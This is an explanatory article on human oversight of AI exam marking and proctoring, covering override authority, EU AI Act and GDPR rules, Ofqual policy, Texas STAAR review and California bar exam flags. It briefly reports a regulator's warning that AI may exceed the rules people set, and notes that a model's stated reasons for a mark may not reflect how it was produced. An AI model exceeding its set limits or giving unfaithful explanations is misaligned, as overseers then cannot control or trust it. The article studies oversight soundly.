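# Human oversight of AI exam scoring and proctoring: override authority, stop rights and override logs

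## How AI scores and monitors exams, and what a human overseer is for

Human oversight of AI in exams means assigning people to check and, where necessary, change an automated system's findings about a candidate. Exam bodies use AI scoring to mark written or spoken answers, and AI proctoring to monitor test sessions for signs of cheating or impersonation. Neither is new to high-stakes exams, whose results can decide a university place, a visa or a licence to practise. Automated essay scoring is well established in the Graduate Record Examination, which American graduate schools use for admissions, and in the TOEFL test of English. Tests that candidates sit at home often rely on AI proctoring. Exam bodies commonly say that a human makes the final decision. Judging that assurance requires a rough understanding of how these systems work and how they go wrong.

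### From an answer to a mark

All AI scoring starts by turning the answer into numbers. A handwritten script must first go through handwriting recognition, and a spoken answer usually goes through speech recognition. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for England's exams regulator Ofqual, describes several ways to score the answer after that. The simplest is a fixed rule, such as one mark for writing "oxygen" and none otherwise, with examiners deciding beforehand whether a misspelling or the chemical symbol counts.

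Scoring essays takes more than that. In a feature-based engine, designers choose measurable properties of a text, such as the complexity of its vocabulary, sometimes more than a thousand. They then fit a statistical model to answers that human examiners have already marked, so that it matches each combination of features to the mark examiners tended to give. If the model is simple enough, a specialist can see how much each feature contributed. Designers also have to decide whether to include features such as the length of an answer, which may help to predict the human mark even though it isn't part of what the exam is meant to assess.

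A neural network trained on human marks does not need the hand-picked list. Training adjusts a very large number of internal weights until the network's outputs closely match the examiners' marks, and nobody, including its builders, can follow how the parts of the text combine to produce a score. Developers can also take a large language model already trained on huge quantities of general text and fine-tune it on marked answers. Alternatively, an operator can give a general-purpose language model the mark scheme and the candidate's answer, perhaps with a few examples, and ask for a mark, without training it on marked answers. This last approach is appealing in England, where exam boards write new papers for each session and almost never try out the questions in advance, so there are rarely any marked answers to train on.

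Ofqual's paper compares these systems on a number of properties. Four of them bear directly on a reviewer's work:

| | Feature-based engine | Neural network trained on marked answers | Language model fine-tuned on marked answers | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an expert fully trace how the mark arose? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does the same answer always get the same mark? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
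| Possible bias from human marking? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Possible bias from other training data? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The inconsistency in the second row arises because language models can give different outputs for the same input, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and because providers sometimes update a model without telling its users. Asking the model for its reasons does not solve the problem in the first row because, as Williamson points out, the explanation a language model prints beside a mark need not correspond to the process that produced the mark. The reliability of the marks has to be tested for every column, and the results for one exam do not carry over to another.

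### From a test session to a flag

AI proctoring uses the camera, microphone and keyboard. *When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) lists facial recognition, voice analysis and typing patterns as the usual signals used to confirm identity. The software also usually raises an alert when a candidate looks away from the screen, when a second person appears in the room, or when it detects a suspicious sound or an unusual movement, according to the same paper. The output is a flag, an alert that the session may involve misconduct.

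Their own example comes from the remote English test run by Duolingo, where all three work. One of the test's detectors looks for copy-typing, which means transcribing text from somewhere else instead of composing it. The software records each key press, how long the key stays down and how much time passes before the next one. From the typing rhythm over short stretches and over the whole response, a model calculates a number. If the number crosses a threshold, the software flags the session. A trained proctor, instructed to treat the flag as a preliminary alert, then watches the recording for independent evidence of cheating and has the final authority to decide whether the candidate broke the rules.

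None of these signals is cheating in itself. A candidate may look away to think, and a relative may walk through the room. At the threshold Duolingo used in the study, the detector was estimated to wrongly flag about 1% of people who were not copy-typing. Because most candidates are honest, even this low rate can produce many false flags. Suppose that 100,000 people sit a test, 1,000 of them copy-type, and the detector catches 800 of those (only the 1% comes from Duolingo; the other figures are for illustration). The detector would also flag 990 of the remaining 99,000 people, so more than half of the flagged candidates would be innocent.

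### Who pays for a mistake

A candidate can lose a grade or a place if a scoring system gives a mark that is too low. An inflated mark can instead harm the applicant who came second, or the patients and employers who later rely on a qualification its holder did not earn. Williamson reports work by Lottridge and colleagues in which scoring engines built on BERT, an early language model from Google, were more prone than a classical engine to overmark essays with shuffled words, off-topic essays and nonsense in complex language.

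AI proctoring can flag an innocent candidate or miss one who is cheating. An innocent candidate who loses a result because a false flag is upheld may also lose a visa or a place on a course. Missed cheating harms honest candidates and anyone who relies on the score. The exam body can reduce one type of error by changing the threshold for a flag, but with the same detector this increases the other.

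Machine errors also spread differently from human ones. Disagreement between two examiners mostly reflects their individual quirks, but disagreement between a machine and an examiner may include a systematic difference, and the same fault will then recur in every answer that shares the feature behind it. An examiner's fault affects only the scripts allocated to that examiner, while an engine's can affect an entire exam. The public seems to mind systematic errors more, since Newton, an assessment scholar whom Williamson cites, observes that parents and students tolerate random unreliability in marking better than bias. An overseer who finds one wrong mark therefore needs to correct it and ask how many others are like it.

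### Where the human stands

One reason to have a human overseer is that even a weak human marker can understand the sentences in an answer, while in Williamson's view no current AI system exercises academic judgement. People may also cope better with a case that resembles nothing in the training data. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They also report the standard objection that organisations automate a task to get past human imperfection and then appoint the same imperfect humans to supervise the machine. A reviewer also cannot make up for a bad system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, advises in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that a system which needs frequent human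 intervention to avoid harm should not be in use until its owner has fixed it.

Exam bodies involve people in different ways. In some processes, a person decides each case, and no score or penalty takes effect without their approval. In others, results go out by default while someone monitors the system, perhaps by checking samples or score statistics, and steps in when something looks wrong. In still others, nobody looks at an individual result until a candidate complains.

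In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Baum and Laux distinguish human roles by causation. A human is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A human "on the loop" has a corrective role and can veto or modify the output of a process that runs by itself. On this account, review on complaint is also corrective, but it comes late, when the candidate may already have lost a place because of the score. Candidates whose marks are too high have no reason to complain, and neither do cheats whom the software missed, so a body that waits for complaints will mostly hear about errors that hurt the complainant.

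Having a human decide each case gives the strongest control in principle, but it is the slowest form of oversight, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. People who supervise aggregate performance can handle high volume but notice harm to an individual late. The book advises layering these forms of oversight according to the stakes.

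A person can have a required place in the process without really making the decision. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as "in the loop" however routine it has become, because the output cannot take effect without it. Williamson, drawing on legal scholarship, notes that the AI remains the decision-maker if a human approves its decision automatically. The two positions are compatible because the first concerns where approval is required and the second concerns what the approver contributes. An exam body can therefore satisfy the first while failing on the second. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues more generally that describing a human as "in" or "on" the loop in a document tells the reader little about who controls what.

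### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues argue that a human overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For an exam reviewer, that means being able to replace the AI's mark in the score of record (the score that is reported and counts), dismiss a flag, or hold back a result. The reviewer need not be able to alter the software. Sterz and colleagues suggest that for a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough if the overseer can disregard its output and report problems to the provider. A "pseudo-option", an action that only seems to have an effect, is not enough. An example is a comment box whose contents nobody considers. England had oversight without causal power in 2020, when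 Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school-leaving grades based on schools' past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the external advisory group that Ofqual had set up could not alter how the algorithm was applied.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about what is at risk, what actions are available and what each would do. A reviewer of marks needs the candidate's full answer, the mark scheme, enough command of the subject to apply it, and some idea of where the engine tends to fail. A proctor needs the recording as well as the flag. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary. An examiner can see that an essay deserves more than it got without knowing why a neural network undervalued it. Time also matters. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations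 for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people with expertise in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. It fails when a reviewer is exhausted, or when the work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander, as it might after three hours of recordings in which nobody does anything. Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. Malice would undermine them, but so can ordinary performance targets. The EDPS describes how staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, passed notices without proper review because management rewarded volume. An exam body that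 pays proctors by the number of sessions they clear would risk the same result.

Sterz and colleagues argue that human oversight is effective when the overseer is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. Power, knowledge and self-control together make a person responsible for an outcome, so it is unfair to blame a reviewer who lacks any of them. The argument is conceptual and does not specify how much of each condition is enough in a given setting. An exam body has to test its reviewers to find out whether they have enough knowledge and attention to catch errors.

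The four conditions distinguish operational oversight of an exam from ceremonial oversight. An oversight point is the step at which someone may or must examine an AI output. Oversight is operational when the person at that point meets all four conditions well enough that their presence makes a wrong mark or a false flag likely to be changed. It is ceremonial when the step exists on paper but at least one condition is so weak that errors would pass through much as they would without the step. Frequent agreement with the AI proves neither, since a good reviewer of a good system will agree with it most of the time, and the difference appears in the cases where the AI is wrong.

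Two hypothetical reviewers, Ruth and Daniel, have the same job title at different exam boards. Both see the same screen, which shows a candidate's essay, the AI's mark and a button labelled "Disagree". The candidate has written the essay as a dialogue, and the AI has given it 11 out of 30. Both reviewers read it carefully and judge it to be worth 19. When Ruth presses the button and enters 19, that becomes the official score before results go out. If Daniel does the same, the candidate still receives 11, and his 19 goes into a file that the software supplier reads once a year. Daniel is as knowledgeable, alert and well-intentioned as Ruth, but his board could remove him from the process without changing any results that season.

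His position may also weaken the qualities he still has. In an experiment on drone oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than those who had one. These are self-reports from a task very unlike marking essays, but they suggest that the four conditions are not independent in practice.

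## What the law and exam regulators require of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee AI systems with a "high-risk" intended use, and its detailed rules on this will apply to many exams. Exam bodies do not have to comply with this or the Act's other high-risk duties until 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those duties but left the core requirements unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

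Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. As of October 2026, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated since the amendment, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Exam bodies still have no harmonised standard that defines "effective" oversight in terms an auditor could measure. However, data protection law already applies to them, as do the exam regulator's rules in England.

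### Which exam systems count as high-risk

Point 3 of Annex III of the Act, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces as amended, lists the high-risk uses in education. These include systems that evaluate learning outcomes and systems that monitor and detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests. In May 2026, more than three months after a deadline in the Act, the European Commission published its interpretation for consultation in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

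The European Commission limits the entry on learning outcomes to summative assessment, which leads to or counts towards a grade or qualification. The entry covers software that only proposes a grade, but it covers a practice tool that gives students feedback only if teachers also use the tool's reports to decide grades.

The proctoring entry covers on-site and online tests, whether the software analyses behaviour live or afterwards. The Commission lists keystroke analysis as an example, so a copy-typing detector like Duolingo's is the kind of technology the entry covers. It does not cover a plagiarism check on homework, because nobody supervises students while they write it. The Act also bans systems that infer emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A proctoring tool that claimed to detect nervousness from a candidate's face would therefore be unlawful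 there, even if a human carefully reviewed its output.

It is less clear whether point 3 covers language and licensing tests. The Commission reads it as applying only within, or in the context of, educational and vocational training institutions. It includes private providers and adult education in that phrase, and a school-leaving exam clearly qualifies. A company that sells an English test to visa applicants may not teach anyone, so it might not count as such an institution. But the draft treats software for self-directed learning as high-risk if it leads to a credential that public authorities recognise, which suggests that such a company should not assume it is exempt.

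Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, and the Commission states that a provider cannot avoid that classification simply by requiring human involvement. An exam board that describes its scoring engine as "only advisory" still has a high-risk system if the engine proposes marks that count.

### The provider's duties and the exam body's

The Act distinguishes between providers, which develop a system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, which use it. For a scoring engine, the provider is often a software company and the deployer an exam board, but a board that builds its own engine is both.

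Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

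Human overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation for anomalies. If an essay engine tends to overmark off-topic answers, its overseers should know that. They also need enough data to notice when the marks on one question begin to drift.

Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence or to miss what the system did not point out. Article 14 particularly emphasizes this for systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, as proctoring systems do when they flag a candidate. But the duty concerns awareness, so a provider might try to meet it with a warning on the login screen, which may not help reviewers catch more errors.

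Human reviewers must be able to interpret the output correctly, using the available tools and methods. A realistic reading is that they should know what a mark or flag means, how uncertain it is, and what kinds of answer or behaviour tend to produce a wrong one. The requirement cannot mean that they must trace how a neural network reached a mark.

The fourth ability is to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Daniel, the hypothetical reviewer whose corrected mark went into a file while the candidate kept the AI's, lacked this ability. If the software gives him no way to make his mark the score of record, the provider has a compliance problem under Article 14. If the software allows it but his board switched off that function, the board has denied him the authority that the Act requires a deployer to give.

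Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. For a scoring engine, a safe state presumably includes holding back unchecked results, since stopping the software after it has released wrong marks would protect few candidates.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Article 26(3), which activeMind.legal's *Article 26* also reproduces, leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. An exam board can therefore choose how many reviewers to hire and how long each has for a script. Neither paragraph sets a minimum time, a maximum caseload or a rate at which reviewers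 must catch errors. A supervisory authority could still argue that a reviewer with 15 seconds for each answer lacks the necessary support, but it would have to base that argument on the word "necessary".

Neither article requires someone to examine every result. Staff who monitor score statistics and can intervene may provide lawful oversight if that is proportionate to the risk. Article 14 requires two people to verify each result separately before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification. That category excludes software whose sole purpose is to confirm that a candidate is who they claim to be, so it would not normally cover the identity check before an online exam.

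### The exception for checks on human marking

Some exam bodies want AI to check their examiners and leave the marking to people. Article 6(3) may allow the provider of such a system to treat it as not high-risk. The system must not pose a significant risk of harm, including by materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also do at least one of the following: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect patterns or deviations in earlier decisions, or prepare for an assessment that a person will make.

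The condition on patterns suits marking best. The European Commission gives the example of an instructor who consistently gives high grades for an assignment, then gives low grades to a group of students who completed it in the same way. The software flags the change but does not adjust any grades itself. A human assessor investigates and decides whether to adjust them.

This exception applies only if the examiner has finished marking before the software runs. The software may compare the examiner's decisions with earlier ones, but it may not work out criteria from the earlier decisions and propose a new assessment. It also may not replace or influence the human assessment without "proper human review". The Commission interprets "proper" as meaningful and comprehensive, so the reviewer must consider what the original examiner considered as well as the software's finding. An alert alone is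 not enough, because the reviewer needs information about the discrepancy.

A common form of quality assurance may fail these tests. Suppose an examiner marks an essay out of 30, an AI engine gives it a second mark, and a senior examiner reviews every essay where the two marks differ by more than five. The engine evaluates the essay, which is a different task from finding a pattern in the examiner's past decisions. The condition for improving completed work does not clearly apply either, since the Commission would exclude software intended to give a materially different result or to change the person's legal or economic position. The Commission also doubts that assigning a score can be a narrow procedural task. On this reading, an engine that never sets a final mark could still be high-risk.

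An AI system loses the exception if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The Commission expects AI systems in education to do this often. The rule can also protect the people who do the assessing. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for deviations in recruitment decisions loses the exception because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Software that an exam board uses to rate the reliability of individual examiners may lose the exception for the same reason, although the draft does not treat software that only finds inconsistent grading as high-risk.

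One of the Commission's proctoring examples is much more permissive. A human proctor sees a candidate repeatedly looking away and asks an AI system to confirm or deny the suspicion of cheating. The system analyses the candidate's data and reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating, and the proctor decides what to do. The draft exempts this system on the grounds that it improves the result of a completed human activity. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, because a suspicion is not a completed decision, and elsewhere the Commission treats software that produces a specific evaluation of a case as playing a decisive role. If the example survives consultation, a tool that confirms proctors' suspicions could avoid the Article 14 duty on automation bias where that bias seems especially likely.

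Providers decide themselves whether the exception applies, but they must document the assessment before putting the system on the market or into service, register the system, and give the documentation to national authorities on request. They cannot avoid the rules by splitting a scoring system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess the modules as one system if together they materially influence a decision about an individual.

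### When a human makes a decision more than automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Nowak* (2017) that exam answers are personal data, and the European data protection regulators give university admission as an example of a significant decision. Article 22 therefore probably covers a fully automated exam grade that determines a place at university.

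Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated marking if the candidate explicitly consents, if it is necessary for a contract with the candidate, or if a law authorises it and protects the candidate's interests. Candidates then have safeguards, including ways to contest the result. Article 22 applies to each individual decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act concerns oversight of the system. If an engine sends out marks while staff monitor only the averages, the board might satisfy the AI Act and still be making solely automated decisions under the GDPR.

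In guidelines finalised in 2018, the European regulators said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. Oversight must be meaningful, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies an automated profile without actually influencing the result does not count. For AI proctoring, this implies that the reviewer should consider any explanation from the candidate as well as the recording.

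In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice considered a decision split between two organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and passed the figure to a bank. The agency argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the person's protection, because the bank might not be able to explain a score it had not calculated.

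The case concerned credit, but the Court's reasoning could extend to exams. If a proctoring company sends a university suspicion scores and the university cancels almost every result with a score above a certain number, the company could not safely assume that the university's signature makes the decision human. The same would be true of a company whose scoring engine proposes marks that an exam board almost always adopts. It is still open to argument how heavily an organisation must rely on a score before the ruling applies.

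Uber deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and maintained that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human contribution was little more than a symbolic act and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. In a companion ruling on the taxi platform Ola, it applied Article 22 to automated fraud scores and deductions from drivers' earnings. The Uber case resembles a remote exam in which software flags a candidate, a distant team confirms the suspicion, and the candidate loses something important. In both settings, an organisation that claims its staff exercised judgement needs evidence of what they did.

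### The United Kingdom's test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on solely automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling. The Act does not specify how long a meaningful review must take or what it must involve, but ministers can make regulations on this.

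Failing the test now has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. UK organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, including human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for especially sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. A proctoring decision that relies on facial recognition may therefore face tighter rules than an essay mark.

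The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in the UK. Its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the 2025 Act, describes the reviewer's role much as the European regulators do. Reviewers should actively check the system's recommendation, have real influence on the decision, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They should also weigh and interpret the recommendation, considering all available input data and additional factors.

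### Ofqual's rule on sole marking

In England, the exam regulator, Ofqual, demands more than data protection law does. Software cannot be the sole assessor of a learner's work, because Ofqual defines an assessor as a person. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes Ofqual's description of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" and who judges a learner's attainment against criteria. Gateway, which awards vocational qualifications, applies the rule to work that schools and colleges mark themselves as well as to its other assessments.

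Ofqual's blog post *Using AI in marking* (January 2026) confirms that using AI as the only means of awarding marks does not comply with the regulations. Ofqual adds that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make results unfair, and that students would find it harder to challenge a mark that nobody can explain. It is more hopeful about using AI to check the quality of human marking and to train new markers, but it wants evidence for the particular context, since marking maths differs substantially from marking English.

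It is not settled how much human involvement would be enough. Williamson calls this "a key regulatory question" and warns that human review is hard to add without losing the savings that make AI attractive.

In most places Williamson writes that AI cannot be the sole mechanism for determining a mark, but in one passage she writes that its use as "a sole or primary marker" would not comply. If an engine marked every script first and an examiner then reviewed each one, the AI would not be the sole marker, but it could still be the primary one. A board planning such a system would need to ask Ofqual which wording applies.

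Awarding organisations already have to give their assessors practical instructions. *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, guidance from NCFE, another vocational awarding body, allows assessors to use AI tools but requires them to review and critically evaluate the outputs. Assessors remain fully accountable for the marks, but this accountability does not show whether they formed an independent judgement before accepting the suggested mark.

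Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that AI was not yet ready for sole marking because it still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge. Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports that he did accept its use for quality assurance, such as detecting unexpected patterns in an examiner's marks. Dyson (2026), in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, previewed a speech Bauckham was due to give in July. In the prepared remarks, he said AI was already cutting costs and increasing accuracy in the qualifications system, but warned that in marking it makes mistakes, hallucinates and reflects biases. He also warned that it could go beyond the rules people had set, particularly in cases they had not anticipated. He insisted that "we must remain in charge" and called for legislation to define what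 AI may do and what it "absolutely cannot", which suggests he thought the existing rules left too much unclear.

### Which rules a nominal reviewer could satisfy

Much of a board's human oversight can look compliant on paper even when the reviewer does little checking. Helen, a hypothetical reviewer, has a degree in the subject, a training certificate and written authority to change any mark. Her board gives her 600 essays a day, and she opens each one, glances at the AI's mark and presses "Approve".

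| Rule | What the board can show on paper | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A working override, a stop procedure, a manual and a warning about bias | A design that does not let people oversee the system effectively |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Helen's qualifications, training record and job description | A workload that denies her the necessary support |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Helen's approval of every mark | Evidence that she has no actual influence on the results |
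| UK data protection law | Helen's approval of every mark | Evidence that her involvement is not meaningful |
| Ofqual's rule | A named person who is accountable for each mark | Evidence that she did not judge the answers against the criteria |

Article 14 is the easiest for Helen's board to satisfy, since most of it concerns what the system allows a reviewer to do. An override may satisfy it even if Helen never uses it. Article 26(2) requires more, but its most visible terms (competence, training and authority) describe the reviewer before she starts work. Companies already tend to treat such duties as paperwork. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight and assume it is enough.

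The GDPR and UK tests are harder to satisfy with documents because they concern what the human contributed to the decision. If Ofqual's requirement for human judgement is read the same way, Helen's routine approvals would not meet it either. But an inspector could not tell from the 600 approvals alone whether she was careless. Time records would help, because reviewing 600 essays in an eight-hour day leaves her an average of 48 seconds for each. Some proposals would test compliance by checking whether reviewers catch known errors. This would provide more direct evidence, but none of the rules discussed here expressly requires it.

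### What the United States leaves to states and contracts

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 14 or GDPR Article 22 for exams. Federal education law requires states to give pupils in public schools tests that are valid, reliable and consistent with recognised professional standards, but it lets each state decide whether a person or software scores the written answers. The main professional standards, which three American research and testing associations published in 2014, call for developers to document the basis for any algorithm that scores complex answers, but do not guarantee every pupil a human marker.

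A state education department can write human oversight into its contract with a testing company. The contract might specify what proportion of machine-scored answers people must rescore, how closely the two sets of scores must agree, and who can halt the release of results. Universities that buy AI proctoring can do the same, as can state professional licensing boards. For private admissions and language tests, human oversight depends largely on the provider's policies and the terms that candidates accept.

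These arrangements can be stricter than the European rules because a contract can set a number where Article 26 uses only the word "necessary". But usually only the department or university can enforce the contract. A pupil whose essay went unread may have no claim under a contract between the state and its supplier, and may never learn its terms.

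## Where human review enters the process

Texas is one of the states that set a minimum share of answers for human review. On the state's STAAR tests, an automated engine scores essays and short written answers, and at least 25% of them then go to human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). People score every answer in the Spanish-language version. How well the 25% rule protects pupils depends on which answers the human scorers see.

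### One essay through the Texas system

Suppose a fifth-grader named Elena wrote an essay for the English-language test in April 2024. The Texas Education Agency's technical report, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, explains how her essay would have been scored.

The software first gives an automatic zero to any answer that is blank, amounts to "I don't know", has fewer than nine words, mostly repeats itself, copies 80% of its text from the test, or is mainly in Spanish. No human scorer sees these answers. They made up about 10% of all essays that spring, or roughly 320,000, and nearly 16% of third-grade essays. The random checks seem to exclude them too, because the random sample was 9.0% of all essays, a tenth of the remaining 90%.

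Many of these zeros are surely right, and the agency chose the rules using answers from 2023. But the agency gave a different impression in its public description from December 2023, where it wrote that answers with "condition codes" (labels the engine attaches to unusual answers) go to trained human scorers. Its list of codes includes blank, very short and copied answers.

If Elena's essay gets through, the engine marks it for ideas and for language conventions. Two statistical models each predict what one human scorer would give, up to three points for ideas and two for conventions, and the engine combines the predictions into a total out of ten. Her essay can then reach a person in three ways:

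- A random draw picks about one essay in ten, whatever score the engine gave.
- Three other condition codes send an essay to an expert scorer. They cover essays full of words that were absent from the engine's training answers, essays that resemble ones human scorers had refused to score, and essays with odd results, such as a good mark for a very short text.
- The engine also calculates a confidence value, an estimate of how likely its score is to match a human's. Essays below the 10th percentile go to human scorers.

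In most cases, two people then score the essay without seeing the engine's marks, and an expert steps in if they differ by more than one point. The human score becomes the score of record.

People scored 28.2% of the 9.7 million answers to the spring 2024 reading and writing tests, including 37.5% of fifth-grade essays and 23.6% of tenth-grade essays. They scored 24.7% of all answers on the tenth-grade exam, English II, just under the 25% that the agency had announced for each course.

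During testing, the agency received four monitoring reports a day. One showed how many answers each rule had sent to people and how many human scores had come back. The others compared the engine's scores with human scores on the random sample, the low-confidence answers and the answers with condition codes. A few days after testing ended, the contractor retrained the engine on the first human scores from the random sample and rescored everything, so Elena's machine score could change without anyone reading her essay. For English II essays, the retraining used only 6% of the random sample, and the agency wants human scores to arrive sooner in future.

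The 25% rule still seems to apply, since Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026), published in September, reports that people review at least a quarter of the scores. The detailed percentages from 2024 may have changed, because the agency was already considering adjustments. One was to stop having people review answers with unfamiliar vocabulary, nearly all of which they had scored zero.

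The September report mainly covers a different check, in which content experts review answers of a word or phrase that did not fit the original scoring rules, such as "ferst" where the right answer was "first". About 27,200 pupils gained credit this way in 2026. The scoring engine had not marked any of these answers, so the corrections don't measure its accuracy. They do show that experts can find thousands of undeserved zeros by reviewing answers that a fixed rule rejected, and the automatic zeros for essays also come from fixed rules.

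### Two designs in Massachusetts

Massachusetts uses AI scoring only for English essays, and people mark all the shorter written answers. According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, last updated in September 2025, the machine gives the first score to every essay in grades 3 to 8. Human scorers also score 10% of these essays to monitor the machine, and any essay it cannot score goes to a person. The state still had a machine-scoring error in 2025 despite these checks.

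In Massachusetts, a machine and a person each score every grade 10 essay, so a serious disagreement between the two scores can be found on any essay. In the lower grades, a person reads only one essay in ten, and disagreements can be found only on those essays.

### One remote exam session

In October 2020, California held its first online bar exam, the test law graduates must pass to practise. The human review of its AI proctoring is unusually well documented. If a candidate often looked away from the screen while thinking, for example, the software might flag the recorded session after the exam.

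A State Bar employee or professional proctor first watched the video and either cleared Marcus or sent him a notice of a possible violation. Admissions managers then reviewed the video again. Bloomberg Law's *Ninety Percent of Suspected Cheaters Cleared by California Bar* (2020) reports that they upheld a notice only if there was "clear and convincing evidence" that the candidate had broken a rule. If they upheld his, Marcus could request a hearing for some types of violation, but not for others, such as possessing notes. He could appeal further to the Committee of Bar Examiners and the state's Supreme Court, according to ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review*.

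| Stage | Candidates | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam online | 8,920 | – |
| Flagged by the software | 3,190 | 100% |
| Received a notice | 432 | 13.5% |
| Violation upheld by 8 January 2021 | 47 | 1.5% |
| Still pending on that date | 6 | 0.2% |

The State Bar of California gave the first figure in its announcement of the results. One of its officials stated the second at a committee meeting on 4 December 2020, according to a video of the meeting described in Bloomberg Tax's *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating* (2020). The other counts come from ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*, which attributes the final outcomes to a State Bar announcement.

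The software flagged more than a third of the online candidates, and reviewers had upheld only 47 cases when the results came out. The software may have correctly detected something in the other cases, such as food or a phone nearby, but a flag alone was very weak evidence of a violation.

The State Bar told ABA Journal that staff had reviewed the flagged videos before the notices went out, but Erin Joyce, a lawyer for some of the candidates, claimed that the notices went out "without humans reviewing the flagged files" to save time. The drop from 3,190 flags to 432 notices suggests some kind of selection, but does not show whether a person made it.

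Other states reported far fewer cases. New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 remote candidates, and Texas sent fewer than 20 notices to its 1,116 remote candidates. Each state set its own rules on conduct, and the head of a rival software company suggested that some may have ignored harmless behaviour, such as a glance off-screen, that others treated as a possible violation. Human reviewers' workload therefore depends on the exam body's rules as well as candidates' behaviour.

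California reviewed its sessions afterwards, but a live proctor could have spoken to Marcus during the exam. Some of the notices concerned eyes out of the camera's view or audio that was not working. A proctor who noticed either problem at the time could have asked the candidate to fix it, which might have prevented a weeks-long investigation. A live proctor can also stop someone from cheating further and ask to see the desk or the room while the evidence is still there.

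A live proctor has to decide quickly, perhaps while watching several other candidates, and a mistaken interruption makes an honest candidate lose time and concentration. Someone who reviews a recording can replay it, compare it with the answers and ask a colleague for a second opinion, but the delay also harms candidates. The State Bar first said that candidates disputing a violation could not sit the next exam, in February, while their case was pending, but by the end of December it had decided to let them register. A sensible division of labour is for live proctors to fix problems and preserve evidence, and for reviewers with more time to decide whether anyone cheated.

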